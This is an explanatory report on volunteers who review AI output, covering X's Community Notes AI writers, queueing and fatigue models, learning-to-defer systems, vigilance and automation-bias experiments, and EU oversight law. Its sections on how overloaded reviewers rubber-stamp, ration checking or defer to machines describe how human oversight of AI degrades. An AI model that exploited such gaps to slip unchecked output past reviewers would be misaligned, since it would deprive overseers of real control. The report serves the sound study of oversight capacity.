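# Volunteer review of AI output: how workload, fatigue and skill affect its quality

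## What volunteer review of AI output is and what it needs

In volunteer review of AI output, unpaid people check text, code or images that an AI system produced. Contributors on the social network X rate AI-written fact-checks, Wikipedia editors patrol recent changes, Reddit moderators remove posts, and open-source software maintainers decide which changes enter a project. Most of this work is older than generative AI, which has added to the workload and made many items harder to judge. The volunteers decide whether an output is published, kept or removed. Together with their rules and tools, they form a *volunteer review layer*.

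### One fact-check, from draft to decision

In October 2025, an MSNBC clip of a large crowd in Boston, filmed that month at a "No Kings" protest, circulated on X. An AI account named Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note on it through Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, in which contributors write short sourced corrections to posts and other contributors rate them. The note wrongly dated the video to 2017, the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) reported in *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

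X does not know how each developer builds such a bot, but one of the first developers published his method. Nathan Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes a process that starts when enough users ask for a note on a post. A research model searches the web, and a second model drafts a note and checks that the linked page supports it. Filters then drop notes on sarcastic posts and notes that correct nothing significant, and the remaining notes go to X without a person reading them.

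Volunteers then see the note, labeled as AI-generated, and rate how helpful it is. X shows the note to everyone only if people who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. In practice this takes at least ten ratings, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), an account by the team that runs the system. Of the notes still undecided in June 2026, 54% had fewer than ten ratings, too few to be shown to everyone however good they were.

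The review worked in the formal sense that the Boston note was never approved, but contributors could still see the draft. Screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on it.

### Why AI changes the balance

The *review burden* on a community is the number of items that need a human decision, multiplied by the time and effort each one takes. The community's *review capacity* is the number of items the available volunteers can judge carefully in a given time. *Utilisation* is burden divided by capacity, with both expressed in hours of careful work. If utilisation is 1 or above, a backlog grows without limit.

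The most obvious effect of generative AI is to increase the number of items to review. The AI account Zesty Walnut Grackle had written 1,143 Community Notes by mid-November 2025, compared with 486 by the busiest human in the ranking Indicator published in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*. At about that time, by CJR's count, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes visible to the public each day. By June 2026, a single AI writer run by the Community Notes team produced 41% of all proposed notes, and all proposed notes relied on the same pool of human raters. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that review AI output, collects similar figures from elsewhere. Researchers who adopted language models posted 23.7% to 89.3% more preprints, depending on their field and background. Patent applications in Japan in December 2025 reached 2.7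 times the previous month's number, though the link to AI drafting comes from the trade press.

The time per item is harder to estimate. A model can produce a plausible answer in seconds, while a reviewer may need minutes to open and compare the sources, or hours to test code. Polished prose and tidy citations used to be weak evidence that someone had put effort into a submission, but they no longer are. Gilbert (2026), who wrote *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, is a researcher who also moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer history questions. Her team used to evaluate expertise, and now it must also work out whether a human wrote the answer. Naito likewise expects doubt about an item's origin to lengthen review, but concedes that nobody has measured by how much.

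Volunteers have to review AI output even when it is good. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months, and raters marked its 1,614 notes more favourably on average than human notes. Each good note still needs ten ratings. The burden is heaviest with *AI slop*, low-quality AI material that the submitter barely checked, because the reviewer then has to do nearly all the checking.

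### Time, skill, authority and information

To judge an item well, a volunteer needs time to examine it, enough information about it, the skill to recognise what is wrong with it, and the authority to act on their judgement.

This overlaps with the definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024), which holds that a person overseeing AI is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power means authority, and epistemic access covers both skill and information. Self-control and intentions concern the reviewer's state, and they matter for fatigue and burnout. The definition doesn't list time separately, perhaps because it describes a person facing a risk rather than a volunteer working through a queue. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) does include available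 time and resources among the organisational conditions of oversight.

Reviewers may have nearly everything they need except time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science a model solution and 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the tests one by one anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops explored how people experienced the task, so they are weak evidence about accuracy. Research on patent examiners, cited by Naito, provides stronger evidence. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less often valid. Examiners are paid professionals, but having less time probably affects unpaid reviewers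 too.

Volunteer reviewers often have only partial authority. AskHistorians moderators can delete an answer or ban an account, but they cannot change Reddit's ranking, which favors early posts over careful ones. Gaube and colleagues warn about this kind of arrangement, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

Communities also differ a lot in how much reviewers know about where a text came from. X labels the notes that come through its official AI interface. The moderators in Gilbert's study often have to guess, and she reports that they have sometimes banned real people they mistook for bots.

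### Review before release and review after release

An item under *review before release* stays hidden or unmerged until a person approves it. Community Notes works this way (only contributors can see the drafts), and so do pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that a *maintainer* must accept or reject. An item under *review after release* is live until a person removes it, as with most Reddit posts and Wikipedia edits.

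A shortage of reviewers delays publication if review happens before release, and leaves some published items unchecked if it happens after. Suppose 120 items arrive each day and the volunteers can check 100. With review before release, the queue grows by 20 a day, and after a month each new item waits behind 600 others, or six days of work. With review after release, 20 of the items that go live each day are never checked, so any bad ones among them stay up.

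How much harm each of these does depends on how the harm builds up. Gilbert explains that a Reddit post collects more upvotes the longer it stays up, and the ranking then promotes it further, so her team removes weak answers instead of waiting for better ones. A week's wait for review of a pull request mostly just inconveniences its author, unless the pull request fixes a security hole.

Community Notes is an awkward case because the post is already live while the note correcting it waits for approval, so readers see the uncorrected post during any delay. The effects of a review shortage can change in other communities too. Maintainers with a long queue may start approving items without examining them (rubber-stamping), which reduces the delay but lets bad items in.

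### Fatigue, burnout and lack of skill

*Fatigue* is a loss of attention or effort within a session, and rest repairs it. A tired moderator might approve the sixtieth answer of the evening despite an invented citation that they would have caught in the first ten. Sterz and colleagues would call this a failure of self-control.

*Burnout* is lasting exhaustion and detachment that a night's sleep does little to relieve. A moderator with burnout may have stopped opening citations months ago because the work no longer seems worth the trouble. Relieving burnout requires changing the work, by giving the moderator fewer items or more help, or by reducing abuse from people whose posts are removed. Volunteers with burnout often leave, and the remaining reviewers then have more items to check.

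A third moderator might be rested and keen but not know the literature on the subject. Training helps, and so does passing the answer to someone who knows the field.

The log records an approval in each case, so telling the causes apart requires looking at when the errors happen. Misses due to fatigue should cluster late in a session and disappear after a break, while burnout should show as a decline over weeks or months. A reviewer who lacks the skill will make errors from the first item, mostly on particular topics. Communities that don't check the timing may prescribe training to reviewers who need rest.

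### How to measure review quality

Five measures are in common use, and each has a catch.

- The miss rate is the share of bad items that reviewers let through.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of good items that they reject or flag. False alarms have victims who can complain; AskHistorians runs an appeals system for people whom moderators accuse of using AI. Not everyone appeals, though, and Gilbert has watched some simply withdraw.
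- Delay is easy to read off timestamps, but the usual figures leave out the items that never got a decision. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study, gives a median of about six hours to a verdict, counting only the notes that received one. Most never did.
- Agreement between reviewers often appears as Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share that chance alone would produce. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, report values of 0.88 to 0.98 between two people who sorted raters' suggestions into categories, which is very high. High raw agreement is no proof of care, however. Two reviewers who wave everything through agree 100% of the time (and kappa is then undefined, since both halves of the fraction are zero).
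- Later reversals count the decisions that someone subsequently overturned. They depend on somebody looking again, so a community short of reviewers will tend to find fewer of them.

Misses are the hardest to observe because reviewers don't know which errors they missed. Naito writes V for the number of items that arrive, p for the share that are bad, and d for the share of bad items that reviewers detect. The institution then sees V·p·d errors, while V·p·(1 − d) pass unseen. Suppose 1,000 items arrive each month, 10% are bad, and reviewers catch 80% of the bad ones. They remove 80 bad items and miss 20. If volume doubles and hurried reviewers catch only 40%, they still remove 80 but miss 120, so anyone tracking only removals would see no change.

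The way around this is to recheck a sample of approved items carefully, but that uses scarce reviewing capacity. Such checks can find errors that reviewers missed. According to figures Naito cites, about one in twenty papers accepted after peer review in 2025 at two large computer-science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented.

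### What European law assumes about human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, and to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking (European Commission, *Article 14*). Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

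Neither duty applies yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. According to an annotated copy of *Article 14*, the start date for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, has a narrower rule that is already in force. When a user complains about a platform's moderation decision, Article 20(6) requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint, so the platform cannot rely on automation alone. Small and micro enterprises are generally exempt.

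The AI Act's human oversight requirements for high-risk systems do not cover most volunteer reviewers. The high-risk categories include employment, education, credit and law enforcement, but not rating a fact-check, patrolling Wikipedia, moderating a history forum or merging code. The Act's definition of a deployer, which Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight* reproduces, also excludes anyone using a system in a personal, non-professional activity. Article 26 could cover volunteers in unusual cases, such as when a charity marks exams with a high-risk system and asks unpaid examiners to oversee it. The charity would then be responsible for training and supporting them.

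Article 20(6) binds the platform company and its complaint handlers. Community Notes raters and maintainers who close pull requests don't handle complaints of that kind. The position of Reddit moderators is less clear, because it is arguable whether a removal under a forum's own rules counts as Reddit's decision. Even if it does, the obligation to provide qualified staff falls on Reddit, and it gives the moderators no right to training and no limit on their queue.

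## Models of review capacity and tired reviewers

Suppose a community has 20 volunteers who each give 5 hours a week, and checking an item takes 4 minutes on average. Together they have 6,000 minutes, enough for 1,500 items. If 1,200 items arrive each week, utilisation is 1,200 / 1,500 = 0.8, and about 20 of the 100 volunteer hours remain free.

Losing four volunteers removes that slack. The sixteen who remain can check 1,200 items, so utilisation is 1.0, and any busy week leaves a backlog that the team never has time to clear. More capacity is lost if the four were the most active. If they each gave 10 hours a week and the other sixteen each gave 3 hours 45 minutes, capacity drops to 900 items and utilisation rises to 1.33.

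A surge in submissions has a similar effect. If 1,800 items a week reach the full team of twenty, the backlog grows by 300 items a week, and after ten weeks it holds 3,000 items, or two weeks of work for the whole team. The volunteers could prevent this by spending only 3 minutes 20 seconds on each item. Naito calls capacity divided by burden the coverage ratio (0.83 here) and notes that when it is below 1, either some items get no review or each item gets a less thorough one. Less thorough review is harder to notice because the queue stays short.

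Slack also runs out if submissions keep growing. Naito models a workload that grows by a fixed percentage each year. At 30% a year, a team of constant size that starts at a utilisation of 0.8 reaches 1.0 after ln(1/0.8) / ln(1.3) ≈ 0.85 years, or about ten months. Doubling the team at the outset delays this by 2.6 years. Adding a fixed number of volunteers every year also delays it, but steady percentage growth in submissions eventually overtakes those additions. If submissions grow by 15% a year instead of 30%, a team of constant size takes nearly 1.9 times as long to reach 1.0.

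Naito proposes limiting the flow of submissions because adding reviewers only delays overload. For a team this close to its limit, though, multiplying ten months by 1.9 gives only nineteen, so doubling the team would help more. Naito wrote the model for patent offices, courts and academic journals, and calls its central capacity limit an uncalibrated hypothesis.

### Why items wait even when the team can keep up

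At a utilisation of 0.8 the volunteers have time for everything, but items still wait, because they arrive irregularly and some take much longer to check than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a paper on AI-assisted work in organisations, calculate the wait with a standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

W = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × S

Here W is the average wait before anyone starts on an item, ρ is utilisation, and S is the average time the team takes to process one item. The term c² measures how much processing times vary, and is their variance divided by the square of their mean. If c² is 1, the middle factor equals 1, and the average total time in the system, waiting plus processing, is S / (1 − ρ). That is 5 times the average processing time at a utilisation of 0.8, and 20 times at 0.95.

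For the twenty volunteers, S is 6.7 minutes rather than 4, because they can finish 1,500 items in a 168-hour week. The formula therefore gives about 34 minutes at 0.8 and a little over two hours at 0.95. Real waits would be longer, because the formula treats the team as a single reviewer who is always on duty. The volunteers work a total of 100 hours a week, so nobody is reviewing for at least 68 hours.

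The formula also requires arrivals to be random and independent of each other. A news event that brings 200 items in an evening breaks this assumption and lengthens the waits. The formula also treats volunteers as interchangeable. If only two of them can judge medical claims, those two may have a utilisation of 0.95 while the team as a whole is at 0.8. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge this problem and suggest defining capacity as the time of the scarcest reviewers instead of total hours.

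AI can lengthen waits even when it shortens the average task, because it makes processing times more variable. In one of the paper's examples, a person takes an hour to do a task by hand, with little variation (c² = 0.10). With AI, the person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that slips through and comes back later as extra work. The average falls to 51 minutes, while c² rises to 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. AI shortens the wait only above about 0.76 tasks an hour, when the team is so busy that the saving in average time outweighs the added variation.

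Volunteers face similar extra work when items that someone passed or rejected too quickly come back as appeals, edit disputes or bug reports.

### Checking less in order to keep up

A long queue can also change how carefully people check, even if nobody is tired. In the second part of Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and examines it only if that probability exceeds a threshold:

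π* = θ / (κK)

K is the loss from an error that gets through, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and θ is the loss from using a minute of the reviewer's time. As the queue lengthens, each minute spent on one draft delays more drafts behind it, so θ rises and the threshold rises too.

When incoming drafts get worse, a draft with a given chance of error can get less review. Risky drafts take longer to check, so the queue grows and the threshold for checking a draft rises. In the paper's worked example, a shift towards riskier drafts raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of error would be checked before the shift but not after it, and one with a 50% chance would get only about a quarter of the time it got before.

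The reviewer in this model weighs delays against errors to do the best they can for the whole organisation. Volunteers may not think that way. Some will check every citation in their own subject and let the queue grow, and others will approve items with little checking because a long queue is embarrassing. Still, the model offers a second explanation when logs show approvals speeding up during a busy week. The reviewers may be tired, but they may also be sensibly rationing their attention, which rest would not change.

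### When volunteers leave

So far the team's size has been an input. But a heavy load can drive volunteers away, and each departure makes the load heavier for everyone else.

With 1,200 items a week, each of twenty volunteers reviews 60 items, which takes 4 hours. If four volunteers leave, the other sixteen have 75 items each, which takes all of the 5 hours they offered. If a fifth leaves, the share rises to 80 items, and if the extra work makes someone else quit, it rises to about 86. Each departure adds more work as the team shrinks. Losing one of twenty volunteers adds about 3 items to everyone else's week, while losing one of ten adds about 13.

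A team like this may look stable for a long time and then collapse. Suppose everyone is willing to stretch to 6 hours, or 90 items. The team can then shrink to fourteen people without anyone exceeding that limit, but with thirteen, each person would have 92 items and everyone would exceed it at once. In practice people's limits differ, so the collapse would probably be more gradual.

The loop depends on the remaining volunteers picking up the missing work. If they stick to their 5 hours, each volunteer's load stays the same and the backlog grows instead, which they may also find demoralising. Recruitment can stop the loop, but new volunteers need training, and their trainers have less time to review in the meantime.

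Neither queue model includes any of this. Bartolucci and Vivo hold capacity fixed, and in Naito's projections it stays level or grows. To predict when the loop would start in a real community, someone would need to know how much each extra hour of work raises the chance that a volunteer leaves.

### Letting software choose what a person sees

A community can let software decide some items and have people review only the rest. Some tools already do this, and a branch of machine learning called *learning to defer* studies how software should choose which items to leave to people.

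The older approach, rejection learning, sends a person any item about which the software is unsure. Learning to defer also estimates whether the person would do better than the software, as *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) explains. Suppose a classifier is 70% sure that a forum answer is AI-written, and the moderators judge answers of that kind correctly 60% of the time. Rejection learning might send the answer to a moderator because 70% is low. A learning-to-defer system would leave the decision to the classifier, since the moderator is more likely to be wrong.

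Such systems aim to make as few wrong decisions as possible, whoever makes them. In the notation of Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, the quantity to minimise is

E[(1 − g) · 1(h ≠ y) + g · 1(m ≠ y)]

where y is the correct answer, h is the human's decision, m is the machine's decision and g is the probability that the machine decides. The function 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all items.

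This expression does not limit how many items one person receives. If one reviewer is better than the classifier and all their colleagues on every item, the best solution is to send that reviewer everything. Alves and colleagues designed DeCCaF (the "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework") to prevent this. One model estimates the correct answer for each item, and a second learns from past decisions how likely each reviewer is to be right about it. A solver then assigns a whole batch of items at once to minimize the cost of errors while giving each reviewer exactly their allotted number. The operator sets these numbers when the batch arrives, which would suit volunteers whose availability changes from day to day.

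Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank-account applications with nine simulated fraud analysts. DeCCaF reduced the average cost of errors by 8.4%. It did better than the main rival method in five of six scenarios, and in the sixth, which was inconclusive, it did no better than assigning cases at random. Its advantage thus depends on the costs of different errors and on how well the second model predicts who will be right.

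They also warn that the system may be unfair to the best analysts, because giving them the hardest cases would make their records look worse. A volunteer community that followed the same rule would give the most tiring work to the people it most needs to keep.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models congestion in human review. Posts wait in a queue for a reviewer, which also delays the decisions that the software learns from. The software learns from an unrepresentative sample, because people see only the posts it selects. Earlier work assumed that human decisions come back immediately, at a fixed cost.

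### A reviewer who tires

DeCCaF assumes that analysts are as accurate on their last case as on their first. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption in FALCON, a deferral system that tracks how many items the reviewer has already handled.

The simulated reviewer becomes more accurate over the first few items and then tires, with accuracy falling along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% a twentieth of the way through the session and then falls towards 70%, dropping fastest about three-eighths of the way through. Only items that reach the reviewer add to fatigue. The reviewer never recovers within a session but starts the next one fresh.

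Under these rules, the system has to plan ahead, because sending a moderately hard item to a fresh reviewer helps now but leaves that person more tired when a very hard item arrives. FALCON learns from many simulated sessions when to send an item to the reviewer, while keeping the number sent within set limits.

On four sets of images, FALCON beat the best of four earlier methods by 0.9 to 3.0 points. The score, out of 100, averages accuracy over different divisions of work between human and machine. On one of the image sets, Zhang and colleagues also trained every method on the fatigue pattern it would face. FALCON's lead then grew with fatigue, from 0.8 points with a reviewer who hardly tired to 3.8 with one who tired normally and 5.0 with one who tired rapidly.

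Every reviewer in these tests was simulated. Zhang and colleagues compared their fatigue curves with data from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' correct recall rate, a measure of accuracy, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. FALCON again performed best when the simulated reviewer followed that decline. This makes the curve more believable, but no real person has worked with the system. Zhang and colleagues concede that people tire in different ways, and that a hard item probably takes more attention than an easy one, whereas in their model every item takes the same amount.

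### When reviewing less catches more

A simpler example shows when to hold items back from a tired reviewer. Suppose a volunteer has a 90% chance of catching each bad item among the first 50 items they check, and that chance then falls by 1 percentage point with each further item, to 89% on the 51st and 40% on the 100th. If 10 of 100 items are bad, spread evenly through the pile, a volunteer who reviews everything catches about 7.7 of the 10 on average.

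Now a filter picks out 60 items for the volunteer, and the other 40 go through unchecked. If the 60 include 9 of the 10 bad items, the volunteer catches about 8.0, slightly more than with full review. If they include only 8, the volunteer catches about 7.1. To match full review, the filter has to send the volunteer about 8.7 of the bad items, so no more than about 1 in 30 of the unchecked items can be bad, compared with 1 in 10 of the whole pile.

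The requirement gets stricter as the filter passes on more items, because the volunteer gains less from the lighter load:

| Items the volunteer reviews | Average detection | Bad items they must include to match full review |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 8.6 of 10 |
| 60 | 89% | 8.7 of 10 |
| 80 | 84% | 9.2 of 10 |
| 100 | 77% | 10 of 10 |

Whether a filter helps also depends on how fast the reviewer tires. If the volunteer lost half a percentage point per item instead of one, full review would catch 8.4 bad items, and a filter that sends 60 items would have to include 9.3 of the bad ones to match that. Many filters that help a reviewer who tires quickly would make this volunteer catch fewer bad items.

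In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a June preprint on people who approve the actions of AI coding agents, Turan (2026) found in a simulation that reviewing only some of the actions worked better than reviewing all of them. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of items, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further item, to a minimum of 20%. Turan acknowledges assuming the shape of this curve without fitting it to data from people.

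If all 100 items are already waiting, however, the community can use the same filter to sort them instead of discarding 40. The volunteer checks the 60 suspicious items first and then, already tired, the rest. They catch about 8.6 bad items with the better filter and about 8.3 with the weaker one, both more than with unsorted full review. Stopping at 60 saves the volunteer's time and energy, which may be reason enough to do it, but it doesn't catch more bad items. Holding items back improves detection only if they arrive one by one and need an immediate decision, so that reviewing an easy item now uses up attention needed for a hard one later.

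A second volunteer helps more than either method. If two people take 50 items each, neither reaches the point where detection starts to fall, and together they catch 9.

### How many flags are wrong

These examples count only the bad items that reviewers catch. Reviewers and filters also flag good items by mistake, and the number of mistakes depends heavily on how common bad items are.

Take 1,000 items, of which 100 are bad. A reviewer who detects 80% of bad items and wrongly flags 5% of good ones produces 80 correct flags and 45 wrong ones. More than a third of the flags are therefore wrong, even though a 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, because there are nine times as many good items as bad ones. If p is the share of items that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

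pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If only 20 of the 1,000 items were bad, the same reviewer would make 16 correct flags and 49 wrong ones, so three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. If 300 were bad, the reviewer would make 240 correct flags and 35 wrong ones. The reviewer would seem far more accurate, with no change in skill, but would miss 60 bad items instead of 4.

If a community that bans AI-written posts adopts a detector while such posts are rare, it will mostly accuse people who wrote their own text. A second look at every flag would protect them and take fairly little time. In the original example, checking 125 flags at 4 minutes each takes 8 hours 20 minutes, compared with almost 67 hours for all 1,000 items. The second look would not catch the 20 bad items that nobody flagged.

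In the formula, the share of bad items that reviewers detect does not depend on how common those items are. But Naito cites research suggesting that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

### What communities would have to measure

To use any of these models, a community needs its own data. Timestamps show how many items arrive and how long they have been waiting. The time spent carefully reviewing each item is harder to measure, because a page can stay open while the reviewer does something else, and because the total should include later work on appeals and corrections. The community also needs to know how much review times vary, since waits depend on the variation as well as the average.

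In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking queue age, approvals per hour, time spent on each item, how often reviewers override the system, and how many planted errors they catch. The first four are easy to collect but ambiguous. For example, approvals per hour rise when reviewers become more skilled, but also when they limit their checking or stop checking. Planted errors can distinguish these cases because the community already knows the right answers.

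A community can also estimate the fatigue curve from planted errors if it places them at random points in a session. It needs about 200 in each part of the session to distinguish reliably between 90% detection early on and 80% later. At 4 minutes each, reviewing all 400 takes almost 27 hours, more than a quarter of the twenty volunteers' combined time for a week. Spreading them over ten weeks is more realistic, at 2 hours 40 minutes a week.

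Filters need a similar test, in which someone carefully rechecks a sample of the items that skipped review. Testing the departure loop requires records of how much each volunteer did in the weeks before leaving, and preferably why they left, since people also leave because of a new job or a new baby.

The fatigue curve may be the hardest of these to measure in a volunteer community. The simulated reviewers keep going until the session ends, whereas a volunteer can stop at any time. Those who tire quickly tend to stop early, so the people still reviewing at item 80 are mostly those with unusual stamina. A chart of average accuracy by position could then look flat even if every volunteer was getting worse. Comparing each person's late decisions with their own early ones removes much of this bias, but people who quit after twenty items have no late decisions to compare.

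## Laboratory experiments on attention, fatigue and trust in machines

Laboratory participants usually work through every item, so the people who tire fastest don't drop out of the data. The experimenter also knows which items are bad and can count misses. But the classic experiments on attention used clock hands, flashes of light and X-ray images, which have little in common with a forum answer that cites an invented book. The few experiments in which people check AI output are closer to what volunteers do.

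### Watching for rare signals

In 1948, Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed this decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

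Psychologists now call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, a paper on detecting the decrement from brain activity, reports that it typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes and that half of it occurs in the first 15.

Someone who catches fewer bad items may have become worse at telling good from bad, or may just have become more reluctant to flag anything. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with a measure of sensitivity:

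d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of bad items that a person flags, F is the share of good items they flag, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a moderator starts the evening by flagging 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, which gives a d′ of 2.56. Two hours later, they flag only 80% of the bad ones. If they now flag about 4% of the good ones, d′ is still 2.56, and they have only become more reluctant to flag answers. If they still flag 10% of the good ones, d′ has fallen to 2.12, and they have become worse at telling bad answers from good ones.

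Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether people lose sensitivity during a session or become more reluctant to report a target. See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell between the first and last parts of a session, with an average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in easy tasks raise hardly any false alarms to begin with. Their false-alarm rate has little room to fall, so growing reluctance looks like a loss of sensitivity.

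Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged creatures from a stream of other words. For one group, the stream included lures, which were words for creatures without four legs. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers counted all the responses. When they compared only the targets with the lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and only a greater reluctance to respond remained. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses are artefacts, but think it goes too far to dismiss them all. They add that people sometimes stop looking altogether, which can resemble a mixture of lower sensitivity and greater reluctance.

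If the problem is mostly reluctance to remove answers, a tired moderator will let more bad answers through and also remove fewer good ones. A community that judges its moderators by complaints about wrongful removals might then think their work had improved.

### When bad items are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it with a simulated baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in that study missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% of bags did.

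In 1,000 bags, these rates would mean 35 misses among 500 targets, compared with 3 misses among 10 targets. The number of misses falls only about twelvefold while the number of targets falls fiftyfold. If volunteers behave similarly, a more accurate AI writer will reduce the number of errors they miss, but by a smaller proportion than the number of errors it makes.

Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the low-prevalence effect, and it has proved hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of the targets when no more than 10% of items contain one.

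People who rarely find anything may get into the habit of answering "nothing here" too quickly, which is how *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains some of these misses. Their attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They missed the rare targets mainly while thinking about something else.

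The opposite problem may arise when bad items are common. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays containing a target from 2% to 36%. As targets became more common, people detected more of them but also raised more false alarms. Moderators who have spent weeks removing AI slop may likewise become more likely to reject good answers.

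None of these experiments used prose. A weapon in a suitcase is visible, but an invented citation can look exactly like a real one until someone tries to find the book. The habit of stopping too early could matter even more when checking citations, because the reviewer must first decide to look up the source.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

According to the theory of *decision fatigue*, making decisions tires people, and those who have made many fall back on the easiest option. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges who took two food breaks a day. The share of rulings in prisoners' favour fell from about 65% at the start of each session to almost zero at the end, and returned to about 65% after a break.

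This comparison is fair only if early and late cases are alike. *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) found that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last in each prison's group. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they accounted for legal representation.

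Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used a simulation to show how a judge who never tires could produce much of the same pattern. Favourable rulings take longer than refusals, and a judge with little time left before lunch will put off a case that looks long, so the last cases before the break are mostly refusals. Glöckner concluded that the parole study overestimates the effect, though a smaller effect remains possible.

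A moderator's log could be misleading for the same reason. Someone with ten minutes left may remove the obvious spam and leave the difficult answers for the next day. Their removal rate then rises towards the end of the session even if their judgement hasn't changed.

Larger tests have mostly found evidence against the theory of decision fatigue. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs and colleagues, 2021) tested the related idea that self-control runs down with use. Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, the effect was close to zero, at 0.06 standard deviations. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson and colleagues, 2025) studied staff on a national medical helpline. The researchers predicted in advance that tired staff would rate cases as more urgent and rely more on their personal habits,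 but the data favoured no difference on both measures. People can still lose attention over a session, as they did in the vigilance experiments, even if each decision doesn't make the next one worse.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports fatigue among people who read AI-written news. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when they increasingly called everything fake. This evidence is weak because about 98% of the texts came from AI models and the reported counts are inconsistent. The paper reports 2,318 judgements, but 1,054 people who each judged at least five texts would have made at least 5,270.

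### Accepting a machine's answer

Automation bias causes what *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A volunteer makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as approving a note because a tool marked its source as reliable. In an error of omission, the volunteer misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it.

In their classic review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute much of people's complacency and bias to attention, since people with several things to do tend to neglect whatever a machine already seems to be handling. They conclude that both experts and beginners make these mistakes, and that training and instructions do not prevent them.

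Evidence on whether time pressure makes reviewers rely more on the machine is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among people who examine tissue samples. The paper also describes a strict way to measure the bias, which is to count the cases where someone first judges correctly and then switches because the machine gives wrong advice.

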